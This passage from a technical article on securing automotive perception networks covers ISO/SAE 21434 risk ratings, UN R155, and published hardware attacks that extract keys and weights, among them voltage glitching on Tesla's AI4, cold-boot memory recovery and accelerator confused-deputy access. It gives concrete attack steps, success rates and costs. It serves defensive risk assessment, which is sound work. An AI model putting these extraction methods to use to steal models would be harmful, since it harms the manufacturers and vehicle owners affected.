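ISO (2021) describes ISO/SAE 21434 as covering a vehicle's electronics from concept to decommissioning. Its threat analysis and risk assessment, which engineers call a TARA, links a thing worth protecting to the ways of attacking it. Take a network that finds pedestrians and vehicles in camera images. The manufacturer encrypts its weights in flash storage, and the computer uses secure boot. The analysis then runs as follows:

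1. **Asset:** the weights, whose confidentiality the manufacturer wants to preserve.
2. **Damage scenario:** a rival obtains the network and avoids much of the cost of developing its own.
3. **Threat scenario:** someone reads or reconstructs the weights from a production car.
4. **Attack paths:** the attacker disturbs the computer during start-up, takes the decryption keys and opens the stored file, or records electromagnetic traces during inference and calculates the weights from them.
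5. **Ratings:** engineers rate the feasibility of each path and the impact of the damage, and combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5.
6. **Treatment:** the manufacturer avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk.

The assets to list in the first step are the weights and also the decryption keys, the architecture and the network's output scores, which are easy to overlook. An attacker can use each of these to get closer to a copy. Gupta and Passerone offer a checklist of eight types of attack on a car's vision system, from poisoned training data to altered inputs. Most do not involve copying the network, so they need their own damage scenarios.

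### Points for feasibility

ISO/SAE 21434 allows three ways of rating feasibility. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. Pickford and colleagues give the values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under 1 week 0; under 1 month 1; under 6 months 4; up to 3 years 10; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
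| Knowledge of the component | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The approach comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a general method for evaluating IT security. ISO (2026) has since published a new edition of that method, but the car standard is still in its 2021 edition, so an assessor should state which set of points a rating uses.

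The factors also need careful definition. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) defines elapsed time as the time it takes to find the weakness and carry out the attack. Pickford and colleagues instead count the time since the attack was published, and therefore give 19 points to an old attack on garages' diagnostic devices. A manufacturer may well have fixed an older weakness, but in an unpatched car a published attack is easier than a new one.

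The window of opportunity has a large effect on the feasibility rating of hardware attacks. Pickford and colleagues give 31 points, or very low feasibility, to an electromagnetic fault that bypasses a password check while a control unit starts up. Ten of those points are for a difficult window, because the attacker has to reach hidden parts of somebody else's car while it is parked or in a garage. An attacker who owns the car has unlimited time, so those 10 points no longer apply, the total falls to 21, and the feasibility rises to low. If the attacker can also buy the fault-injection tool from a catalogue, the equipment counts as specialised rather than bespoke, so the total falls to 18 and the feasibility rises to medium.

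### Rating two routes to the perception network

All the scores below are assumptions for an imaginary vehicle computer. The attacker is a rival's laboratory that has bought several cars.

| Factor | Keys after a boot fault | Exact weights from electromagnetic traces | Approximate copy from electromagnetic traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 7 | 7 |
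| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **17 (medium)** | **29 (very low)** | **23 (low)** |

The scores for the boot fault are based on one expert, less than six months of work, fault-injection equipment that anyone can order, and chip documents that suppliers share under confidentiality agreements. These assumptions are plausible because the speakers at the German hacker congress obtained keys from a Tesla computer by disturbing its supply voltage. The chance that a single disturbance works affects the rating only through elapsed time, since an attacker with a test bench can use a script to repeat the attempt for hours.

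The electromagnetic attack requires more from the attacker. Horváth and colleagues found that every published method for recovering weights either assumes that the attacker knows the architecture or has to extract it first. The attacker also has to know the network's input values. The assumed scores are therefore for an attack that needs several experts, up to three years, and confidential knowledge of how the accelerator arranges its arithmetic. The time would also depend on the number of traces needed.

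Errors also spread from layer to layer, because the attacker must predict the first layer's output to calculate the second layer's weights, and a mistake in the first layer's weights makes that prediction wrong. Simulations by Horváth and colleagues indicate that these errors make current methods inefficient for whole networks. A rival that accepts an approximate copy can tolerate small errors, or recover only part of the network and train the rest on its own recordings. If this cuts the work to less than six months, the total falls from 29 to 23. If the manufacturer also built its network on a published architecture, the knowledge score might drop from 7 to 3, giving a total of 19 and medium feasibility.

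The boot-fault rating is 17 whether the rival wants an exact or approximate copy, because the keys decrypt the complete file.

When several attack paths lead to the same threat, engineers commonly give the threat the rating of the easiest path. The threat to this network therefore has medium feasibility, and shielding the chip against electromagnetic measurement would not lower that rating while the boot fault still works. Once the manufacturer fixes the boot sequence, the electromagnetic path becomes the main concern.

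The totals are less exact than they look. Totals from 20 to 24 share one feasibility level, but 19 falls in another, so a one-point error can change the result. An assessor should try the neighbouring scores for each uncertain factor and report whether the level changes. The assessor should also repeat the rating when somebody publishes the attack, because publication can make it more feasible without any change to the car. With instructions and a ready-made tool, a proficient person might need a week, which gives 3 points for expertise, 4 for equipment and none for the other factors. The total of 7 means high feasibility.

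### Impact and treatment

Engineers rate an attack's impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Synopsys, a supplier of chip-design software, points out that these ratings must reflect the impact on the road user, not the company. The theft of a network therefore rates as negligible in all four categories, however much the manufacturer spent on the model, because the car still drives, the owner loses no money and nobody learns where the owner has been.

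ISO/SAE 21434 lets a company add impact categories if it documents them, and a manufacturer that cares about its model should do so. It might add business loss and rate theft of the model as major. Each company also chooses its own table for combining impact and feasibility into a risk value. If the table assigns a major impact a risk of 3 at medium feasibility and 2 at low feasibility, the boot fault would put the risk at 3. Fixing the fault would lower the risk only to 2, because the easiest remaining attack would be to make an approximate copy from electromagnetic traces.

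A manufacturer might prefer to justify encrypting the weights on safety grounds and rate the impact of their theft as severe, because the weights help an attacker design stickers that mislead the car. But encryption reduces that risk only if the stickers are harder to design without the weights. Defending against boot faults is easier to justify on safety grounds, because an attacker who bypasses secure boot may be able to run altered driving software. The safety budget can therefore fund work on the start-up sequence, which also protects the model.

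The manufacturer can avoid the risk by not installing its best network in cars with weak hardware. It can reduce the risk with technical measures, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that a manufacturer that decides to reduce a risk sets a cybersecurity goal, such as "nobody can read the weights from a production car", while one that shares or retains a risk writes a cybersecurity claim. Retaining the electromagnetic risk is defensible if the manufacturer expects to replace the network before anyone could finish extracting it.

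A goal this broad is hard to pass on to a chip supplier. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes a proposed addition called targeted attack feasibility, which states how hard an attack should be once the protections are in place. For the perception network, the manufacturer could demand very low feasibility for key extraction. To meet that target, the supplier would have to add at least 8 points to the present 17. Raising the time the attack takes to as much as three years would add 6 points, and requiring bespoke equipment would add 3.

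The same document is to define cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how thoroughly engineers must work and how independent their assessor must be. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) proposes no assessment at level 1, an assessor from outside the team at level 2, and one from outside the department at level 3. The level depends on the impact and on whether the attack works over a data connection or needs physical access. Theft of a neural network would probably receive a low level, because the impact on road users is negligible and the most effective attacks are physical. The manufacturer should probably still order an independent assessment, which it is free to do at any level.

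Wooderson expected ISO/SAE PAS 8475 to be published in early 2026, but the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, still lists a draft dated July (*ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026). A second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is further away. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work to begin in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change in scope.

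### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer needs type approval for cybersecurity before it can sell a new type of car. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The United States does not apply it.

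The manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the set of processes it uses to find and handle risks. These processes must cover development, production and use until the last car of the type is off the road. The certificate lasts for up to three years. For each type of car, the manufacturer must also carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, put proportionate protections in place, test them, and be able to detect attacks. It must report to the approval authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, notes that these requirements map closely onto ISO/SAE 21434.

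The risk assessment has to consider every threat in the regulation's Annex 5. Entry 19.1 is the "extraction of copyright or proprietary software from vehicle systems (product piracy)", and entry 19.3 is the extraction of cryptographic keys. The annex does not mention neural networks, but both entries are listed under the extraction of "vehicle data/code", and it would be hard to argue that this excludes a file of weights. The regulation also includes harm to "the organization" in its definition of risk, which is broader than the road-user ratings in ISO/SAE 21434. A manufacturer that leaves model theft out of its analysis because it would not harm drivers has therefore overlooked a listed threat.

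Type approval is poor evidence that a model is hard to extract. A manufacturer can consider a threat without preventing it, and the regulation sets no minimum number of attack-potential points and does not specifically address side channels. The authority tests a sample of the protections, focusing on risks that the manufacturer itself rated as high, so it may never examine the protection of the weights.

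The pending changes would not alter this. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that a UN working party in September discussed proposals on vehicles built in several stages, arrangements for approval authorities and separate approval for components. Component approval might eventually allow the maker of a vehicle computer to have its product approved once for several carmakers.

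### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to security standards

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI components that behave unsafely, such as a network that misses a pedestrian in fog. It covers safety requirements for the component, the quality and completeness of training data, design measures that catch errors, testing, monitoring in use, and the written argument that the system is safe enough. It complements ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Like other publicly available specifications, it is valid for three years and can be extended once for three more.

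ISO/PAS 8800 has no point system for rating attackers and leaves model theft to ISO/SAE 21434. It does not require manufacturers to keep weights secret, so a manufacturer could publish every weight in its perception network and still meet the specification. Safety and security overlap when an attacker changes the weights, because test results for a network mean little if the car runs different ones. A safety argument under ISO/PAS 8800 therefore depends on signatures and secure boot, but not on encryption.

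## Encrypting stored weights and protecting the keys

Encrypting a file of weights is easy, but the key is hard to protect because the car needs it whenever it starts. The key, or the means of obtaining it, therefore has to be inside a computer that the attacker may own. Manufacturers use a chain of protections that begins with a small program nobody can change and ends in memory that only the accelerator can use. Each protection relies on the earlier ones, so an attacker who breaks an early one often gets past several later ones.

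Tesla's AI4 computer, also known as Hardware 4, is a well-documented example because Kühnapfel and colleagues, three researchers from TU Berlin and one independent, attacked one and presented the results at RuhrSec, a security conference in Bochum. Their slides are undated, but they refer to an attack from December 2023, and RuhrSec lists no 2024 edition. The talk was therefore most likely given at the conference on 20–21 February 2025, which HGI's *RuhrSec 2025 offers knowledge transfer and networking* announced.

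### The root of trust and secure boot

When a chip powers on, it cannot yet verify that the software in its flash storage is genuine, so it first runs the boot ROM, a small program built into the silicon at the factory. The boot ROM and the permanent data it relies on form the root of trust. They have to be trusted without verification because nothing runs earlier that could check them.

In each AI4 SoC, a separate security processor starts first. Its boot ROM reads a root certificate, which contains a public key, from a flash chip on the board. The ROM computes the certificate's fingerprint and compares it with one stored permanently inside the SoC. If they match, the ROM uses the root certificate to verify a second certificate, the second to verify a third, and the third to verify the first replaceable program. That program verifies the next, and so on until Linux runs on the main processors.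 Having several certificates means Tesla can lock away its most important signing key and use another for everyday releases. The flash chip also holds a revocation list, normally used to withdraw leaked keys.

Secure boot stops an attacker from replacing the software in flash with a version that copies out the keys. This works only if nobody has stolen the private signing keys, no signed program has a flaw that lets an attacker take over, and the chip performs its checks correctly.

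Signed updates extend the same protection to software that arrives later. They stop an attacker from installing altered programs, but an old release keeps its valid signature after someone finds a vulnerability in it. Unless the car also has a version counter that only goes up, an attacker can reinstall the old release and exploit the vulnerability.

Engineers need access to the chip during development, usually through a debug port that lets them halt a processor and read its memory. Before sale, the manufacturer closes the port by burning fuses, tiny elements in the chip that change state permanently. Otherwise, an attacker could plug in a debugger and read the keys. This protection works only if the chip always reads its fuses correctly, and one NVIDIA chip in Tesla's earlier cars did not always do so.

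### Encrypted storage and its limits

In AI4, a circuit the team calls the flash memory protector encrypts data on its way to the main storage chip and decrypts it on the way back. Someone who unsolders the chip and reads it in another device gets only encrypted data.

The computer creates the storage key itself. A second small processor, which handles safety functions, generates a random seed. The security processor combines the seed with a secret that belongs to the SoC and writes the resulting key into write-once memory. The computer then deletes the seed. At each start, a hardware encryption engine loads the key from that memory.

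This kind of storage encryption does not stop an attacker who already controls the computer's software, because the circuit automatically decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. Tesla therefore encrypts the weights a second time, with a key that the main processors never handle in readable form.

### How the weight key reaches the accelerator

Kühnapfel and colleagues call this second key the weight encryption key, or WEK. It reaches the accelerator in five steps:

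1. The Autopilot computer asks Tesla's server for the WEK. A board key, unique to the computer, identifies it to Tesla.
2. The server encrypts the WEK so that only that SoC can open it, and signs the package.
3. The safety processor checks the signature with a Tesla public key from its firmware. With the security processor's help, it then decrypts the WEK.
4. The safety processor encrypts the WEK again with a key specific to the SoC, adds a code that reveals any later change, and saves the result in flash. Encrypting one key with another is known as wrapping.
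5. When the car needs the network, the main processors load the encrypted weights into secure memory. The safety processor unwraps the WEK and decrypts the weights there.

The second step uses elliptic-curve arithmetic to agree on a secret over a connection that others might be watching. The SoC has a private number d and a public key dG, where G is a fixed point on the curve. For each package, the server picks a new private number e and sends eG along with the encrypted WEK. The server calculates e(dG) and the SoC calculates d(eG). Both results are the same point, because

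e(dG) = d(eG) = deG.

Someone who sees only dG and eG cannot practically calculate the shared point. Both sides hash the point with SHA-256 to get an encryption key, which the server uses to encrypt the WEK.

Wrapping lets the car start without a mobile connection. It also ties the stored WEK to one SoC. If someone copies the flash contents to another AI4 computer, that computer cannot unwrap the WEK because its SoC has a different wrapping key.

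The decrypted weights are supposed to stay in the accelerator's secure memory, because the main processors run Linux and much other software, and a flaw in any of it might give an intruder administrator rights, as the Tencent researchers had on an older Tesla. On AI4, such an intruder can copy the encrypted weight file and the wrapped WEK but should not find the weights or the WEK in readable form. This assumes that the main processors cannot turn off the secure memory's protection, that nobody reads its contents by other means, and that the safety processor runs only Tesla's software. The last assumption matters most here, since the WEK is briefly readable in the safety processor's own memory.

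### The voltage fault on AI4

A processor needs a steady supply voltage. If the voltage drops very briefly, some circuits may not finish their work in time, and the processor may skip an instruction or use a wrong value. In voltage glitching, a form of fault injection, attackers cause such errors deliberately.

The team replaced Tesla's root certificate in the flash chip with its own and briefly lowered the security processor's voltage during start-up. Most attempts failed, but in a few the boot ROM continued as if the certificate's fingerprint had matched the one inside the SoC. The remaining checks then passed, because the ROM was checking the team's programs against the team's own certificates. This let the team start a recovery version of Linux that accepted remote logins.

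Kühnapfel and colleagues succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, about one in 206, on the one SoC they measured. Their equipment made 33.38 attempts per second, so a success took about 6 seconds on average. If each attempt has the same chance, an attacker with this setup has a 99% chance of success within 30 seconds. Preparation takes much longer because the attacker must remove components from the board, build the electronics and find settings that work. Another AI4 chip may need different settings or have a different success rate.

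The slides list which keys the team considered extractable:

| Key | Purpose | Assessment by Kühnapfel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | Extractable |
| Flash memory protector key | Encrypts the main storage | Extractable, marked with a question mark |
| Weight encryption key (WEK) | Decrypts the network's weights | Extractable |
| SoC root key and SoC AES/HMAC key | Protect or generate other keys | "Seem to be safe" |

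The WEK and the board key were exposed because they pass through ordinary processor memory, where a program running on the right processor can read them. The SoC's AES/HMAC key instead goes into a key slot, a register inside the encryption engine. Software can tell the engine to encrypt or decrypt data with the key in a slot, but it cannot read the key itself. The team recommends using key slots wherever possible.

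Keeping the SoC key secret does not protect the weights, however. An attacker who controls the small processors can make the engine unwrap the WEK and then read it from memory. With the WEK and the encrypted weight file, the attacker can decrypt the network on an ordinary computer without accessing the accelerator's secure memory. The slides describe this way of getting the weights but don't show a decrypted network. An attacker would also have to work out the compiled format that Tesla uses for its accelerator.

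### The 2023 attack on Hardware 3

Three of the same researchers had attacked the previous computer, AI3 or Hardware 3, and presented the work at the German hacker congress on 27 December 2023. According to CCC, the attack gave them administrator rights and Tesla's code, and one of the keys they obtained identified that particular computer to Tesla. The talk's summary does not mention a key for the weights, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) reports that encryption kept some of the data inaccessible. The claim that an attacker can obtain the weight key is therefore based on the later AI4 work.

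The AI3 board came from a scrapped car and the tools cost about €600, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*, a report republished from the German magazine stern. Keysight considered the method basic and wrote that any professional hardware security laboratory should be able to demonstrate such problems. It was also surprised that the chip had no protection against faults. Keysight sells security testing, so it has a reason to make neglected testing look serious, but the low cost of the tools supports its view.

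Kühnapfel and colleagues found "no new mitigations" in AI4 and used mostly the same attack as on AI3. AI4 was already in cars in 2023, months before the AI3 talk, so Tesla did not necessarily ignore their warning. Tesla could add mitigations in the AI4 revision due in 2027, although the revised computer may have more memory but still use the same security processor.

The team told Tesla about its AI3 findings. Halfacree (2024) reported in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* that Tesla had not responded publicly, though it had dealt quickly with the team's earlier attack on its infotainment computer. Tesla seems not to have replied publicly about AI4 either.

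### NVIDIA's Tegra X2

Tesla's designers could have known about this kind of attack before AI4 went on sale. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) broke the start-up protection of NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip used in older Autopilot computers and in Mercedes-Benz and Hyundai infotainment systems. They worked on a Jetson TX2 development board rather than a car.

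The weakness was a test function that NVIDIA had left in the boot ROM. It accepts code over a serial connection and runs it with the highest privileges, without checking a signature. It was meant for examining faulty chips, and fuses disabled it in products on sale. But the boot ROM reads those fuses with ordinary instructions, so a voltage fault at the right moment made the chip behave as if the function were allowed. The first success took about eight hours of automated searching, after which the researchers could repeat it within seconds.

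They then copied the complete boot ROM and the fuse values and used them to decrypt the next start-up program, which NVIDIA supplies in encrypted form. The researchers could read the fuse keys because the test path, unlike the normal start-up path, did not block access to the keys once the chip had loaded them. A chip designer can avoid this by making the hardware erase or lock every key before any test function starts, even one that customers should never reach.

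One secret in the chip may have affected more than one product. Bittner and colleagues inferred from an NVIDIA patent and other documents that NVIDIA can assign up to 63 keys, one per manufacturer, for delivering secrets safely to a factory. These keys are in the boot ROM, so their owners cannot change them after production.

NVIDIA repeated the experiments and confirmed that faults affect the X2 and earlier chips. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures, which would include the Orin chips in many current cars. This is the company's own statement, and NVIDIA did not say how well the countermeasures work.

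A fault attack on one board can also expose a flaw that attackers can use on other boards without a fault. In *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze used fault injection to copy the boot ROM from an X2 development kit, then found a mistake in the code for its USB recovery mode. The mistake lets an attacker run code with the highest privileges on any X2, and in December 2025 she reported that it also works on Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers. The attacker needs access to the USB connection but doesn't have to disturb the voltage. NVIDIA no longer makes the X2, according to Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026), but cars with the chip are still on the road, and any secrets they contain remain exposed.

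### Why boot ROM faults are hard to repair

A manufacturer can normally fix a mistake in a car's software with an update, but not a mistake in the boot ROM, which is part of the silicon. MITRE's *TID-220* describes such a flaw in the recovery mode of the Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch game console. Nobody could patch it on consoles already sold, so only newly manufactured ones could include a fix.

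Some chips allow small changes to the boot ROM's behavior. The X2 applies a few patches from fuse memory before it runs most of its boot ROM. But fuse memory holds little, and burning a wrong value could stop customers' cars from starting. A patch could repeat a check that an attacker had learned to skip, but it could not add a missing voltage sensor. Replacing the vehicle computer would solve the problem, but every car would need a workshop visit and a new board.

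A similar flaw, CVE-2026-25262, became public in 2026 in Qualcomm chips that are also used in cars. Kaspersky (2026) found that a mistake in the boot ROM's recovery mode lets someone with a few minutes of physical access bypass secure boot. Kaspersky reported the flaw in March 2025, and Qualcomm acknowledged it the following month. OffSeq's *Breaking down the new Qualcomm chip vulnerability* explains that Qualcomm cannot patch existing chips and plans to correct future designs.

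The chips confirmed to be affected are mostly modems and older phone processors. In a car, they are more likely to handle the mobile connection than to run the driving neural network. Kaspersky lists car components among the affected products but did not announce an attack on a particular car. It advises controlling physical access to devices during supply, repair and disposal. This helps owners who worry about a dishonest garage, but it doesn't protect a carmaker from an attacker who has bought the car.

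Flaws in later start-up programs are easier to fix. In *Security Advisory*, ONEKEY describes how its researchers got administrator rights early in an NVIDIA Jetson board's start-up and recovered the key to its encrypted storage. The mistake was in a replaceable part of Linux, so NVIDIA could release an update. A designer should therefore keep the boot ROM as small as possible and put anything that might need correction in programs the manufacturer can replace.

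### Making faults harder to exploit

Repeating a security check is one of the easiest defences to add. Suppose AI4's boot ROM compared the root certificate's fingerprint twice, and an attacker needed a separate fault for each comparison. If each fault worked once in 206 attempts, both would work together about once in 42,000 (206²). At 33 attempts per second, the average time to success would rise from 6 seconds to 21 minutes with two comparisons, and to about three days with three.

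Even three days is a short time for a rival's laboratory, so the chip should also limit how often an attacker can try. At one attempt every ten seconds, defeating two comparisons would take about five days on average, and defeating three would take nearly three years. The chip has to record each attempt in permanent memory before it makes the comparison, or the attacker can cut the power after a failure and leave the attempt unrecorded. Such a limit is awkward in a car because a weak battery can interrupt start-up many times in a row, and the owner still expects the car to work afterwards.

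These times are based on the optimistic assumption that the faults are independent. A single longer disturbance may upset two closely spaced checks, and an attacker who has learned to time one fault will find the next one easier. A random delay between the checks makes both attacks less reliable.

Bittner and colleagues list further software measures. A program can represent "accept" and "reject" by long bit patterns that differ in many places, so one wrong bit does not turn a rejection into an acceptance. It can also confirm that a loop ran to the end and use a counter to detect skipped steps. The researchers saw most of these measures in leaked source code for a revised version of the X1, but not in the X2. Engineers also have to test the compiled program, because a compiler may remove a second check that looks unnecessary. One tool for such tests, GLITCHGLÜCK, uses simulations based on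 a chip's physical layout to find where duplicated instructions still fail, according to USENIX's *WOOT '25 Technical Sessions* (2025).

A voltage sensor instead monitors the supply voltage and resets the chip when it drops abnormally. NVIDIA has patented a version in which circuits on one supply line monitor another, so that an attacker who disturbs a single line does not also disable its sensor. Bittner and colleagues think this approach is promising but warn that some disturbances may cause errors without triggering the alarm. An attacker can also cause faults with an electromagnetic pulse instead of by disturbing the power supply. False alarms are a particular concern in a car because a reset at speed would interrupt the driving software. A designer could reduce that risk by using the most sensitive setting only during start-up and while the chip handles keys.

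A manufacturer can cover the circuit board's power lines with hard resin or metal shielding and put capacitors, which smooth the voltage, inside the board, where they are hard to remove. NVIDIA suggested these measures to Bittner and colleagues for chips that it could no longer change. These protections slow attackers down, but a well-equipped attacker can still move the SoC to a specially made board without them.

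A Mercedes-Benz immobiliser, the device that prevents a car from starting without its key, shows how several layers of protection can hinder an attack. *Happy Little Accidents*, the outline of a TROOPERS conference talk, describes a voltage attack that "almost broke" it. The speakers had to deal with an unusual pin layout, a custom microcontroller, scrambled memory and hardware that prevents writable memory from running as code. Even so, the outline includes extracting the firmware. An immobiliser's defences succeed if the attacker can't start the car, but someone trying to steal a neural network may only need to read the firmware, so the same protections would be worth less there.

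### Limiting what a stolen key opens

No countermeasure makes faults impossible, so a manufacturer should also plan for key extraction. It can start with an encryption engine that puts the unwrapped WEK straight into a key slot and can send decrypted weights only to the accelerator's memory. A program on the safety processor could then read neither the WEK nor the weights. An attacker could still run the network on that computer, but could not easily copy it to another. Hardware has to enforce these restrictions, since an attacker who has broken secure boot can replace any software that enforces them.

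The chip can also make its keys depend on the software it is running. Let S be a secret that never leaves the hardware and H(P) the fingerprint of the first replaceable program P. The wrapping key is then

K = HMAC(S, H(P)),

where HMAC is a standard function that turns a secret and a message into an unpredictable value. If an attacker uses a fault to start a different program, its fingerprint differs, the chip calculates a different K, and the stored WEK does not open. The attacker needs another fault to falsify the fingerprint. The price is some extra work for the manufacturer, because an update to P changes K as well. The car must then wrap the WEK again or fetch it from the server, and the server must refuse to send it to a computer running a program it does not recognise.

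Giving each car its own keys limits other kinds of damage. A thief with one AI4 board key can pose as that computer but not as others in the fleet, and Tesla can block it without affecting other cars. Separate keys do not protect the weights, because every car has the same ones. If Tesla distributes a single encrypted file, which would be simplest, the WEK is also the same in every car.

The remedy for a leaked WEK is to replace it. If each release of the driving software has a new WEK, a thief who posts one online exposes only that release. Wrapping makes replacement easy, because the server only has to send each car a short new key along with the update it would have downloaded anyway. But replacing the key cannot make a copied network secret again, and the old version may remain useful to a rival for some time.

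It also does little against an attacker who still has a working computer. At 6 seconds per success, someone with a prepared AI4 board can extract the next WEK as soon as it arrives. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to stop sending keys to that computer. It could refuse requests from computers whose cars insurers have written off, and investigate computers that request every update while their cars never move. A rival could get around both checks by using a computer from a car that it keeps insured and drives occasionally.

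## Protecting weights in memory during inference

Encrypting the stored model file protects the weights only until the car loads them. Many designs then leave a readable copy in DRAM, and an attacker who can read DRAM can get the weights without the decryption key.

Keeping the entire network inside the chip would avoid this, but the chip's internal memory is far too small. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) lists 4 MB of internal memory for the deep-learning accelerator on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin board. Li Auto's vision-language model takes up 2.2 GB at 8 bits per weight, 550 times as much.

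### One layer's path to the accelerator

A layer with a million 8-bit weights occupies 1 MB. When the car starts, software decrypts the weights and writes them to DRAM. For every camera image, the accelerator then fetches them by direct memory access (DMA), without help from the main processors. The weights cross the circuit board from the memory chips to the SoC, where the accelerator holds them briefly in its internal memory and feeds them to its multipliers. The next layer's weights then overwrite them in the internal memory.

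| Location | Who could read the weights there, without further protection |
|---|---|
| Flash storage | Only someone with the key |
| DRAM | Software with administrator rights, another device with DMA, or someone who reads the chips directly |
| Connection between DRAM and SoC | Someone who attaches recording equipment to it |
| Accelerator's internal memory | The next program to use the accelerator, if nothing clears the memory first |
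| Multipliers | Nobody directly, though their power use and radiation may reveal something |

DRAM is the most exposed of these because the main processors and the accelerator usually share the same memory chips. Naskar tested this exposure on a Jetson AGX Xavier, the board that preceded Orin, with two small image networks and one small language network. A program with administrator rights located the weights in DRAM and copied them. Every byte matched the original, and the program did not need to exploit any software flaw.

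A manufacturer can remove the software interface that Naskar used, but that does not stop an intruder who takes control of the operating system.

### Reading the chips or their connection

An attacker who has the computer on a workbench can bypass the operating system. One method uses an interposer, an adapter that sits between a memory chip and the circuit board and copies the signals to a recorder. In a vehicle computer, the attacker would first have to unsolder the chip and remount it on the adapter. The recorder must also keep up with the memory, which on NVIDIA's Thor transfers up to 273 GB per second. However, the same weights cross the connection for each image, so an attacker could record a small part at a time and assemble the parts later.

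An attacker may find a spare expansion port easier to use. PCIe, a fast connection for storage drives and other devices, can let a connected device read DRAM directly. The Good Penguin, an embedded-software firm, identified this risk while reviewing a product based on NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, even though the product encrypted its stored files. The firm would have preferred to disable PCIe, but its customer needed it for a storage drive.

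### Data left in memory after a reset

DRAM holds each bit as a small electrical charge, which drains away when the power goes off, but more slowly when the memory is cold. In a cold-boot attack, someone chills the memory, interrupts the power, restarts the computer with their own program and copies whatever data remains.

*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) used this attack to copy neural networks from a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, that used an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 as its accelerator. The Pi prepared each network before sending it to the stick, so the Pi's memory contained a readable copy. Encrypting the network's files with Intel's software did not prevent the attack because the Pi had to decrypt them to prepare the network.

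The researchers cooled the memory to about −30 °C with an air duster and restarted the Pi from their own memory card. The equipment cost less than $10. They attacked six small image-recognition networks 100 times each and recovered the architecture every time, because the file described the layers in structured text, in which errors were easy to correct. About 0.04% of the recovered weights were wrong. The copies lost at most 0.5% of the original accuracy. For one network, about 98% of the adversarial images for the original also worked on the copy.

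The team recovered 99.96% of the memory at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and only 62% at −10 °C. Repeating the attack hardly helped because the same bits tended to fail each time. The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which one wrong bit can turn an ordinary value into an enormous one. The researchers therefore assumed that true weights lay between −5 and 5, and halved any value outside that range until it fitted. Errors in an 8-bit network can't be detected this way because each of the 256 possible values is plausible, but a single wrong bit also does less damage.

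When up to 1% of bits were wrong, a rate similar to those in earlier cold-boot studies, the copied model's accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Training the damaged copy to imitate the original's outputs reduced the accuracy loss to below 10% in most tests.

A car with secure boot is harder to attack, because the attacker would have to either defeat secure boot with a voltage fault, as Kühnapfel and colleagues did on Tesla's AI4, or read the cold memory chips without using the SoC. Recon's *Ice Ice Baby* (2023), the outline of a conference talk, describes a robot that extracts the contents of soldered memory chips from running devices and costs less than $1,000 to build. Rules inside the SoC about which processor may read which addresses do not prevent this, because they do not change what the memory chips contain. AI4's secure memory would have the same weakness if it is part of the ordinary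 DRAM and Tesla does not encrypt it.

### Misusing the accelerator's access

An operating system normally stops one app from reading another app's memory, but an accelerator may have access to both apps' memory. A malicious app can then submit a job that makes the accelerator read or write memory the app itself cannot access. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack because the accelerator uses its legitimate access on behalf of an app that lacks it.

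In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) examined seven accelerators for small devices, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. They found the attack feasible on six and say it affects more than 128 SoC designs and over 100 million devices. The manufacturers acknowledged the findings.

The paper's abstract names the manufacturers but not the chips, so it doesn't show whether any of the seven chips was made for cars. NVIDIA, NXP, Texas Instruments and Hailo all sell automotive chips, but these may have different access controls from the companies' other products. The New Indian Express report on the study mentions cars only as one of the places where companies are putting AI processing. A carmaker should therefore ask its supplier about the exact chip and driver version.

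The cause is a design choice that makes inference faster. *Speed Kills*, an earlier talk by Danduri based on NXP's software, explained that the main processor keeps a separate address table for each program, while the NPU has one table for all of them. The NPU receives commands with no information about which program sent them, so it cannot check whether that program may use the addresses they contain. Even if the driver keeps the operating system's memory out of the table, one program can still reach another's data.

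In a car, that data might include the driving network's weights if the app and the network share an accelerator. XPeng's G7 runs its cockpit network on a separate chip, which rules out this route unless the chips can read each other's memory. A manufacturer that puts everything on one SoC to save money loses that separation.

### Limiting what an accelerator can reach

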